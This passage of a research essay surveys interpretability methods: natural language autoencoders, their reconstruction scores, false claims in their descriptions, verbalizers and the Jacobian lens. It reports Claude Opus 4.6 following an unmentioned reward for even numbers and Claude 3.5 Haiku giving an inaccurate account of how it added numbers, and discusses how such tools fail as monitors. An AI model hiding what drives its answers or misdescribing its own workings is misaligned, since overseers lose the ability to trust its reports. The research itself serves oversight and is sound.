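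Text from other sources may not work as well. In May 2026 Johnny Lin and David Chanin of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, gave a reconstructor the labels of sparse autoencoder features. The vectors it produced were almost always very different from the features' directions. Lin and Chanin call their tests unscientific and suspect a conceptual error in the method. The reconstructor had also learned to rebuild whole activations, and a feature is only one part of an activation.

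### Why an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the meaning survived

Variance measures how much activations differ from one another, but the most important differences may be small. Suppose 95% of the variance among some activations comes from the topic of the text and 5% from whether the sentence contains "not". A description that gives the topic but omits the "not" would have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.95, but a reader couldn't tell "the drug is safe" from "the drug is not safe".

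*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses Fisher information to find the directions in which a small change to an activation most affects the predicted next token. These aren't necessarily the directions in which activations vary most, and the NLA's loss doesn't account for them.

FVE can also be too low, because some information in a description does not raise it. Lek and colleagues give an example in which the activation is an arrow pointing left, right, up or down, each equally likely. If the description is "horizontal", it rules out half of the possibilities, but the reconstructor must still give a single answer, and the average of left and right is zero. Its best guess is therefore the same as it would be with no description. In general, a description improves the loss only through what it reveals about the average of the activations that fit it.

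The experiments show a similar mismatch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models and tested how well the descriptions revealed facts they expected the activations to contain. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training and the best results on four of the five tests. This comparison is loose because the models themselves differ. But even for Opus 4.6 alone, accuracy on a text-classification test rose only from 83% to 86% during training.

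Lek and colleagues tested what survives more directly by having another language model answer questions from the description alone. Using descriptions from the NLAs they had trained, this model classified the original text correctly 78% to 84% of the time and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. To see whether its accuracy depended on more than the general topic, they also gave it the description of a closely related text with a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ in who lent the book.

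Before reinforcement learning, the reader assigned the right answer about two to three times as much probability when given the correct description as when given the related one. After a few hundred training steps, the ratio was between three and eleven. So the descriptions contain details specific to the text, and more of them as the FVE rises, although many of their other claims about the text are false. FVE is a reasonable guide to progress while training one NLA, but it doesn't measure what share of the meaning a reader gets.

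### How many words would an activation need?

We can estimate whether 500 tokens have room for an activation at all. Information theory gives the smallest number of bits that allow a reconstruction of a given quality. If each number in the activation varies independently along a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and all of them have the same spread, the minimum is

½ · log₂(1/(1 − FVE)) bits per number

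At an FVE of 0.75, this is exactly one bit. The squared error is a quarter of what it would be if we guessed the mean, so the typical error is half as large, and halving an uncertainty takes one yes-or-no answer.

An activation in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers. A 500-token description of it in readable English would carry about 2,000 bits, assuming 4 bits per token, because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it. The upper limit for 500 tokens is about 8,500 bits, since the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows up to 17 bits per token, but text that reached this limit would be gibberish.

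| FVE | Bits per number | Bits for 4,096 numbers | Tokens of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.31 | about 1,300 | about 320 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | about 3,600 | about 890 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | about 4,800 | about 1,190 |
| 0.99 | 3.32 | about 13,600 | about 3,400 |

On these assumptions, 500 tokens of English could reach an FVE of only about 0.49. Lek and colleagues got about 0.75 on models of roughly this size, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

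The most likely source of the error is the assumption that variance is spread equally across directions. Suppose that 400 directions in the activation space hold 80% of the variance, divided equally among them, and the other 3,696 hold the remaining 20%. A description could then reach an FVE of 0.7 by recovering 87.5% of the variance in the 400 directions and ignoring the rest. That takes 1.5 bits per direction, or 600 bits, which fit into 150 tokens. Assuming a bell curve can also only raise the estimate, because no other distribution with the same spreads requires more bits.

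So lack of room doesn't explain why NLAs stop at 0.6 to 0.8, at least if activations are as uneven as in this example. Room would become a problem for a nearly exact description. Once the reconstruction is so good that every direction matters, each tenfold cut in the squared error requires another 1.66 bits per number, or about 1,700 more tokens for this activation.

### Quoting the input

Quoting the text that the model was reading specifies an activation exactly, in far fewer bits. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it on that text and get the same activation, for an FVE of 1. If the text has 20 tokens, the quotation takes at most 340 bits. The calculation above required more because it treated the activation as an arbitrary list of numbers, rather than as something the reader could compute with the model.

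Conversely, the activation determines the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that language models of the usual kind are almost certainly injective, meaning that different inputs never give the same output. If a model starts with random weights and is trained for any finite number of steps, the probability is zero that two different prompts will produce exactly the same final activation at the last token.

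The proof uses the fact that, for any two prompts, the distance between their activations is a smooth function of the model's weights. It is smooth in a strong sense, which means that the distance is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on an infinitely thin set of settings, like a line drawn on a dartboard. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by describing a setting at which the two prompts give different activations. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of landing in the thin set, and the researchers show that training doesn't move them into it.

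The result doesn't hold for every network. The thirteen-unit network from earlier sections has exactly the same hidden state for 0000 and 1100, and its ReLU units lack the smoothness the theorem requires. The theorem is about real strings of tokens, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only in a restricted sense, since their components are not one-to-one for arbitrary vectors.

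Computers round numbers, so two prompts could still produce the same activation. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports the same for Llama 3 and Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits a modest number of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers, and the hardest pairs became harder to tell apart as the texts got longer.

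Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. It tries tokens for the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. With GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Recovering the prompt from the last position's activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem, there is only one correct answer and the difficulty is in computing it.

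Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a method fails to find some information about the input in an activation, the information is still there. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. Changing one comma in a long prompt must leave some trace in the last activation, though the trace can be tiny. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two most similar activations out of 100,000 prompts were only 0.001 apart at the first layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues assumed injectivity, among other conditions, when they proved that a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm, so the injectivity theorem makes their warning more relevant to language models.

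Like the numbered key to the thirteen-unit network's states, a quotation identifies the state exactly but doesn't show what the model has concluded or what it will do next. An NLA could also get a high score by quoting the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took their activations from texts longer than 500 tokens, so the verbalizer can't quote everything, but it sometimes copies whole sentences. Each copied sentence helps the reconstructor, which is a partial copy of the model and can redo some of the computation, while a person reading the same sentence can't.

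### What gets lost between one mind and another

A similar loss of information may explain why people find their own experiences hard to put into words. *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Xu Ji, Eric Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring the richness of an experience by how much information it contains, and its ineffability by how much of that information is lost when the person reports it. In the speedometer example from the previous section, about 4.6 bits of information about the needle's position are ineffable for someone who can only sound the tone.

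In their account, some of the loss happens before anyone speaks, because working memory settles into a limited number of stable states. Putting the experience into words then loses more, because separate symbols can't capture all of its rich, many-dimensional structure. They also argue that less is lost when the speaker's and listener's minds work more similarly.

In NLAs, the reconstructor is an almost ideal reader, since it starts as a copy of the model that writes the descriptions and trains on thousands of them. It may recover a precise activation from a phrase like "formal historical chronicle" that gives us only a vague impression. An FVE of 0.7 therefore measures how much a near-copy of the model can recover, and a human overseer would probably recover less. The separate reader in the experiments by Lek and colleagues is a better stand-in for a person, although it is also a language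 model.

Words can also force a choice that a vector leaves open. Most reasoning models think by writing one token at a time. Researchers have built versions that feed the last internal vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token, and they call each of these vectors a continuous thought. In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), Hanlin Zhu and colleagues studied what this adds when the task is to decide whether one point in a network of one-way connections can be reached from another.

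Suppose roads lead from town A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, and we want to know whether we can get from A to E. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, the first continuous thought is roughly A + B + C, and the second is A + B + C + D + E, which contains the answer. A model that writes a single town at each step has to pick B or C. If it picks B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back.

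A two-layer transformer can provably solve the task in D continuous steps, where D is the length of the shortest route between the two towns that are farthest apart. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes out tokens, the best known guarantee grows with the square of the number of towns. That is on the order of 10,000 steps for 100 towns, though someone may yet find a faster method. In the paper's experiments, models trained to use continuous thoughts learned to hold several routes at once without anyone showing them how.

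All of this can still be put into words. "We can reach B and C from A" describes the first continuous thought quite well, and a longer sentence would describe the second, since the description grows with every town the search has reached. It also needs a number for each town if the vector represents some more strongly than others. The information is lost when the model has to output a single town and continue from there.

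## Does text that recovers an activation tell the truth about it?

A description can let a reconstructor rebuild an activation quite well and still contain false statements. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source text gave Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as his real name. The NLA's description correctly conveyed that the text was revealing somebody's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis and, a few words later, as Tracy Ellzell.

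Anyone who has the source text can catch a mistake like this. Statements about what the model is doing, such as "the model is hiding its mistake", are much harder to check, and an overseer would care most about them.

### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction can't show that a description of an activation is true. They divide a description into an identifying part, which picks out the activation, and a characterizing part, which gives its role in the computation. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did.

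Their main example is a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose that its role is to soften bad news, and compare three descriptions:

1. "Apologetic words. The model is softening bad news."
2. "Apologetic words."
3. "Apologetic words. The model is estimating the reader's social class."

If "apologetic words" already gives the reconstructor all the information it needs, all three descriptions get the same score, although the second omits the state's role and the third gets it wrong. If the extra sentence does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on whether it moves the vector closer to the target, which a false sentence can also do. We could test the descriptions by suppressing the state. If the model then began to deliver bad news bluntly, that would support the first description and count against the third, but it wouldn't bear on the second, which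 makes no prediction.

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is a limiting case. The two parts of a description can overlap, because an activation's role may be what distinguishes it from similar activations. For example, "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" would help identify a state if that state differed from another mainly in the planned rhyme. Even then, the reconstructor might need only the word "rabbit", so "the text mentions a rabbit" might score just as well.

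An older method had a similar weakness. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of individual units in GPT-2 and scored each label by how well it predicted the unit's activity on other text. According to Šekrst and Geld, they acknowledged that this score can't distinguish what a unit responds to from something that occurs alongside it. If apologies and bad news always appear together in the test text, the labels "apologies" and "bad news" score equally well. Huang and colleagues also examined explanations of individual units in 2023. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies among those showing that explanations in ordinary language can be unreliable.

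### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

One good reply to Šekrst and Geld is that editing a description can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They then did the following:

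1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted the first vector from the second.
3. They added this difference, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's activation at the end of the first line and let the model continue.

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one mentioning "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently produced "mouse". The Haiku test used an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had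 located the planning.

A vector built from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, then steered the model with the difference between the vectors built from the original and edited text. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. This is stronger evidence, because the edit didn't insert the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment does not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

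Šekrst and Geld accept these results but deny that they support the reconstruction score. They argue that the edited words lead the reconstructor to a different region of the activation space, which shows only that the words pick out a different state. The researchers learned what that state does through an intervention, by steering the model and watching its output. The second experiment also doesn't show what kind of state the researchers changed. The added vector might have worked like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The model could respond to it the same way whether the original state was a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give even answers.

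This answer seems right about the score, but it also suggests an easy test, which Šekrst and Geld recommend. We can edit a claim about a state's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction does change, we can steer the model with the difference between the two versions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. A failed steering test would be only weak evidence against the claim, because the rabbit edit failed about half the time even though earlier research had found the same kind of planning in another Claude model.

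### Why training doesn't remove false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and check the claims about the source text in the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions. A substantial fraction of the claims were false, and this fraction stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the description got the subject right but included a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that the text didn't mention. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

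If false claims made reconstruction worse, training should gradually remove them. To test this, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is a poor check on any single claim.

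Šekrst and Geld think the second pattern shows that the reconstructor rewards closeness rather than truth itself. They explain the first pattern by saying that true claims are usually the closest. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still indicates that the text is about Korean history. They also point out that all the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

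When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support rose as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, this share was between 76% and 93%. The measure is strict, since it can count a claim as unsupported merely because the source doesn't state or imply it. Differences in the models and in how claims were judged may also explain why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a flat rate instead.

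According to Lek and colleagues, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner reported in July 2026 that NLAs with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy, but their explanations differed in plausibility. We would expect this if reconstruction accuracy doesn't depend much on whether the explanations' claims are true.

### Changing one claim

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. He used a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with the reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor turned each of two descriptions into a vector and chose the description whose vector was closer in direction to the real activation. This judge has the advantages over a human reader described in the previous section, and it also has the activation itself for comparison.

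The NLA described activations from 40 conversations. A judge compared each description with descriptions of activations from other conversations, and chose the right one in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then made copies of the descriptions with a single claim changed, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The judge chose the original over the altered copy in only 60.2% of comparisons. These comparisons covered 35 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the judge may have done no better than chance. The altered descriptions identified the right activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

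The geometry helps to explain this. The vector rebuilt from an unaltered description was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras's theorem, which is a good approximation here, the new error is about

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false claim added about 0.06 degrees to the error, while a description of a different activation added almost 24 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees on average. The judge therefore tended to rate a false description in the original words above a true one in slightly different words.

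The experiment assumes that the NLA's original description was true, but Lek and colleagues judged 93% of the claims made by Anthropic's released NLA for this model to be unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was false, the judge had no true version to choose, which would push the result towards 50%. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims. It also tested only claims about the conversation, not claims about the model's plans or intentions.

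### Is the verbalizer describing the model or itself?

A true claim may also reveal nothing about the model under study, because the verbalizer is a language model that has learned facts of its own. If an activation comes from a sentence about France and we ask about the currency, the verbalizer could detect "France" in the activation and supply "the euro" from its own training. Its answer would be correct even if the model under study had learned nothing about French money.

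Li and colleagues therefore ask whether verbalizers convey privileged information, which we can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They tested two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another run of a language model and has that model describe it, usually without extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

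The first test removed the activations. The researchers took six sets of questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses, and gave a model only the input text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only model were both right 64% of the time on average, and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model got 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has found anything in the activation beyond the input.

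The second test checked whether a verbalizer could in effect be recovering the input and answering from that. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations. An ordinary language model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text and did about as well as LIT on most of the six sets. This is unsurprising given the injectivity theorem in the previous section, under which activations almost always determine the input. So a correct answer has at least two explanations that involve no privileged information.

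For the third test, Li and colleagues invented people whose names and attributes didn't exist anywhere else, and taught their biographies to the target model but not to the verbalizer. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes, which included each person's country and favourite food. In another version, the researchers gave the invented people ordinary attributes, but shuffled them so that they no longer fitted the stereotypes associated with the names. The verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target model had learned.

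Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching the biographies to the verbalizer but not to the target model. An accurate report on the target would have contained none of these facts, but the verbalizer's answers matched the biographies between 12% and 50% of the time. Some of these matches were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes got several attempts at each question. The zero scores could also have occurred because the activations didn't hold the facts in an easily readable form. In a related experiment with invented people, a simple probe trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

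These experiments didn't test NLAs, but Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence that NLAs can reveal more than a model will report. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and looked for information that the model might use to predict text but is unlikely to state when asked. They asked Qwen about the age of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of an English essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 wordings of these questions, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself.

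The reader was the same model in both cases, so its general knowledge can't explain the improvement. But the verbalizer had received extra training and might have worked out some of the answers itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was also far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. So the clues were in the input, and the NLA brought out information that Qwen didn't report when it read the text directly.

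### Better reconstruction and fewer false claims

Lek and colleagues tried to improve NLAs by changing the reward. In their arrow example from the previous section, the description "horizontal" earns no reward because left and right average to zero. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the true arrow points right but the noisy copy leaves both right and up possible, "horizontal" earns a reward because it rules out up. Flow-NLA combines the results over many levels of noise.

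The table compares Flow-NLA with the ordinary method on the three models.

| Model | Claims without support: ordinary | Claims without support: Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description: ordinary | Writing defects per description: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

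Accuracy in classifying the source text from the descriptions changed by less than one percentage point. Scores for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification fell by two points for Qwen and four for Apertus, and rose by about two for Gemma. The new reward improved the descriptions, but most of their claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that this reward still depends on predicting the activation, so it can also reward unsupported wording.

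Bazzani and Mossing took a more direct approach, giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, together with a learned summary of earlier positions in the text. The reconstructor still rebuilt an activation from a single layer. After the usual training, they added 50 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones. These rounds made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

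Rewarding accuracy throughout training had worked less well, because the descriptions became vague. For example, one source text announced an event run by a Korean language program, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA rewarded for accuracy throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university, which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. Adding the reward only at the end of training largely avoided this problem.

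The accuracy reward also can't do much to improve claims about the model's own processing, because the judge was instructed to give no credit and no penalty for claims it couldn't check, with the model's inner state listed as an example. Training can therefore make the checkable parts of a description more accurate without making its account of the model's reasons any more reliable. Readers might trust that account more because the details around it are correct.

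More training on the reconstruction score didn't reliably help either. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction score kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem. They suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

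One of their tests did check a claim about why the model had acted. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it chose the wrong answer, the researchers removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. They then asked a judge to decide from the NLA's description alone whether the mark had caused the mistake. Neither the new methods nor training beyond the first 100 rounds improved performance on this test. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs gave no advantage over reading the transcript for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

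## What does a model compute that it cannot report?

Bazzani and Mossing's experiments with Qwen suggest that a model can hold information that it doesn't report when asked. To find out how common this is, researchers need to know which parts of an activation a model can report, and to compare a model's reports about its own workings with what it does.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

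Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for the first task, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For each token in a model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that tends to make the model say that token, either immediately or later in the text. It works as follows:

1. Take an activation at one layer and position. Work out how a tiny change to each of its entries would change each entry of the final-layer vectors, at the same position and all later ones. The resulting table of rates is called a Jacobian.
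2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 samples of text. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. To read an activation h, multiply it by J, which takes the place of all the remaining layers. Then apply the model's usual last steps, which rescale the vector (norm) and convert it into a score for every token (the matrix W).

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 without changing their order. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

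The averaging separates what the model could output in many situations from what it is about to output in one. Suppose a small push in some direction changes the score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 in three texts, and the score for "web" by 6, −3 and −3. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "spider", although the push raised the score for "web" more in the first text.

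Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer to "6". Across 50 prompts that required an unspoken step like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

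### A small part of each activation

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a sum of enough token directions could match almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of only a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, each with a positive strength. Every activation has a J-space part, which is the closest such sum, and a remainder.

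They settled on 25 because, in the middle layers, that was typically about how many directions they could add before another one improved the match no more than a random direction would. Those directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance among activations, beyond what random directions would explain. By this measure, at least 90% of the activity lies outside the J-space.

Twenty-five directions needn't mean 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readout at any one time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When all 80 words in the list belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet. The model seems to have been representing the category, which the lens could only show as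 many separate animal names. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache had suspected, before they saw the list experiment, that reading the contents as output tokens might inflate the count, because several tokens can describe different aspects of one object or scene.

The J-space part of a representation is small, but it largely determines what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of its choice with that of another item. Only 6% to 7% of the variance of a typical concept's representation lay in the J-space. Swapping just that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% or so, at the same strength, did this in only 5%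 of trials, and in none when the researchers also kept the relevant J-space directions from changing.

This is partly a consequence of how the researchers built the lens. They chose its directions for their effect on the model's words, so we should expect those directions to affect its reports. More surprisingly, the same directions also carry unspoken steps like "spider". In another 90 two-step questions, the researchers identified the unspoken step without the lens, then separately swapped the J-space part of its representation and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the relevant J-space directions were held fixed.

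### What the model can do without it

The clearest examples of unreported information come from tasks that use the same fact in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it read a question about the passage. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information that guided its writing was intact even though its report contradicted it.

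The researchers also returned to line breaks. Claude 3.5 Haiku was shown earlier to place these by comparing positions on two curves. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a text with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the readout, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move its line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout and the model answered "46". The same replacement changed the answer to "65". So the model can report the count when asked, but it doesn't need the reportable version to break lines.

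For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared directions for tokens that the model was already likely to output next, so as to disrupt its reasoning without simply blocking its answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls this deleting the J-space entirely, which overstates it. The effects still differed sharply between tasks:

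| Little or no change | Fell well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step reasoning |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translation and summarising |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | Trivia questions without answer choices |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies and writing sonnets |

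The model also did much better at maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Written steps seem to replace some of what the J-space does.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing doesn't, but they acknowledge that they can't predict which of the two a new task will involve. They also propose that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space, but that would make their claim about automatic processing true by definition. Some of the damage to sonnets and summaries may instead have occurred because long answers are easier to disrupt than a single choice. This doesn't explain why accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions, which need only a word or two.

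Anthropic obtained these results on its own models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

The model may still be able to report a concept that is missing from the readout. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". It also does poorly with some single tokens. Swapping one country for another redirected the model's answers in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping one number word for another failed in all 48. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that don't match the number words.

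The lens is also informative only from a little over a third of the way through the model to just before the end. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the next token the model will output. In the first third, its readouts are mostly noise, either because those layers contain nothing the model could report or because the lens can't read them.

The lens is also limited to first-order effects, the effects of very small changes. Suppose a ReLU unit's total input is −0.5. A tiny increase leaves its output at zero, so the Jacobian shows no effect, although an increase of 1 would switch the unit on. Averaging over many texts helps, since the unit will already be on in some of them. But averaging also hides any direction that makes the model say a word only in rare circumstances.

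Even a correct readout only lists concepts. Like a list of sparse autoencoder features, it doesn't show which proposition they form or whether the model believes it. In one experiment, researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose in the readout, but the output of a probe for signs of Python outside the J-space barely changed. A reader who saw only the word could wrongly conclude that the model had mistaken the code for Python.

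*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) addresses the restriction to single tokens with a method called Concept Lens. The method treats high-ranking tokens as possible beginnings of longer phrases, and the model completes each one with the original text in view. For example, "Black" might become "black hole". The method then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember it, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." It measures what the phrase adds to the activations on that unrelated sentence, and ranks the phrases by how well that addition matches the activation under study.

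The researchers tested Concept Lens on 2,400 prompts that required an unspoken concept several tokens long. Across five open models, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten at one or more middle layers on 36.6% of prompts. The template lens, an earlier extension by Gurnee and colleagues that needs a list of phrases in advance, reached 21.7%. Concept Lens reached 54.5% when it took its starting tokens from a different single-token lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and lens. The main difficulty is therefore generating the right phrase as a candidate.

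Phrases in a readout can also show more than single words do. A model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both puzzles in a pair, although one puzzle contradicted itself. For that puzzle, the readout included "contradiction between the statements", but the model's answer did not mention the contradiction.

### Carrying a one that wasn't there

Lenses and verbalizers describe a model without relying on its own account of itself. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with the mechanism it used. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other computed the last digit exactly, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

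When asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and the model had probably learned the explanation from text written by people. The method gives the right answer, so checking the arithmetic could not have shown that the model had described its own computation wrongly.

Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the way people sometimes invent explanations for their own behaviour. They suspect that what a model can report from its J-space is limited in the same way, but say this isn't yet well documented. The addition study came before the J-lens and used a different model.

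One of the J-lens results suggests how such a gap could arise. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. It showed the result of each step but nothing about how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. A model that reported only what was in its J-space could give the intermediate results truthfully but would have to guess at its method.

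While a transformer writes its explanation, attention can retrieve information from the activations at earlier positions, as long as it comes from a lower layer. The design therefore doesn't make the method permanently inaccessible, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account seems to reflect what training taught it to say rather than a barrier between computing an answer and explaining it.

### Noticing a planted thought

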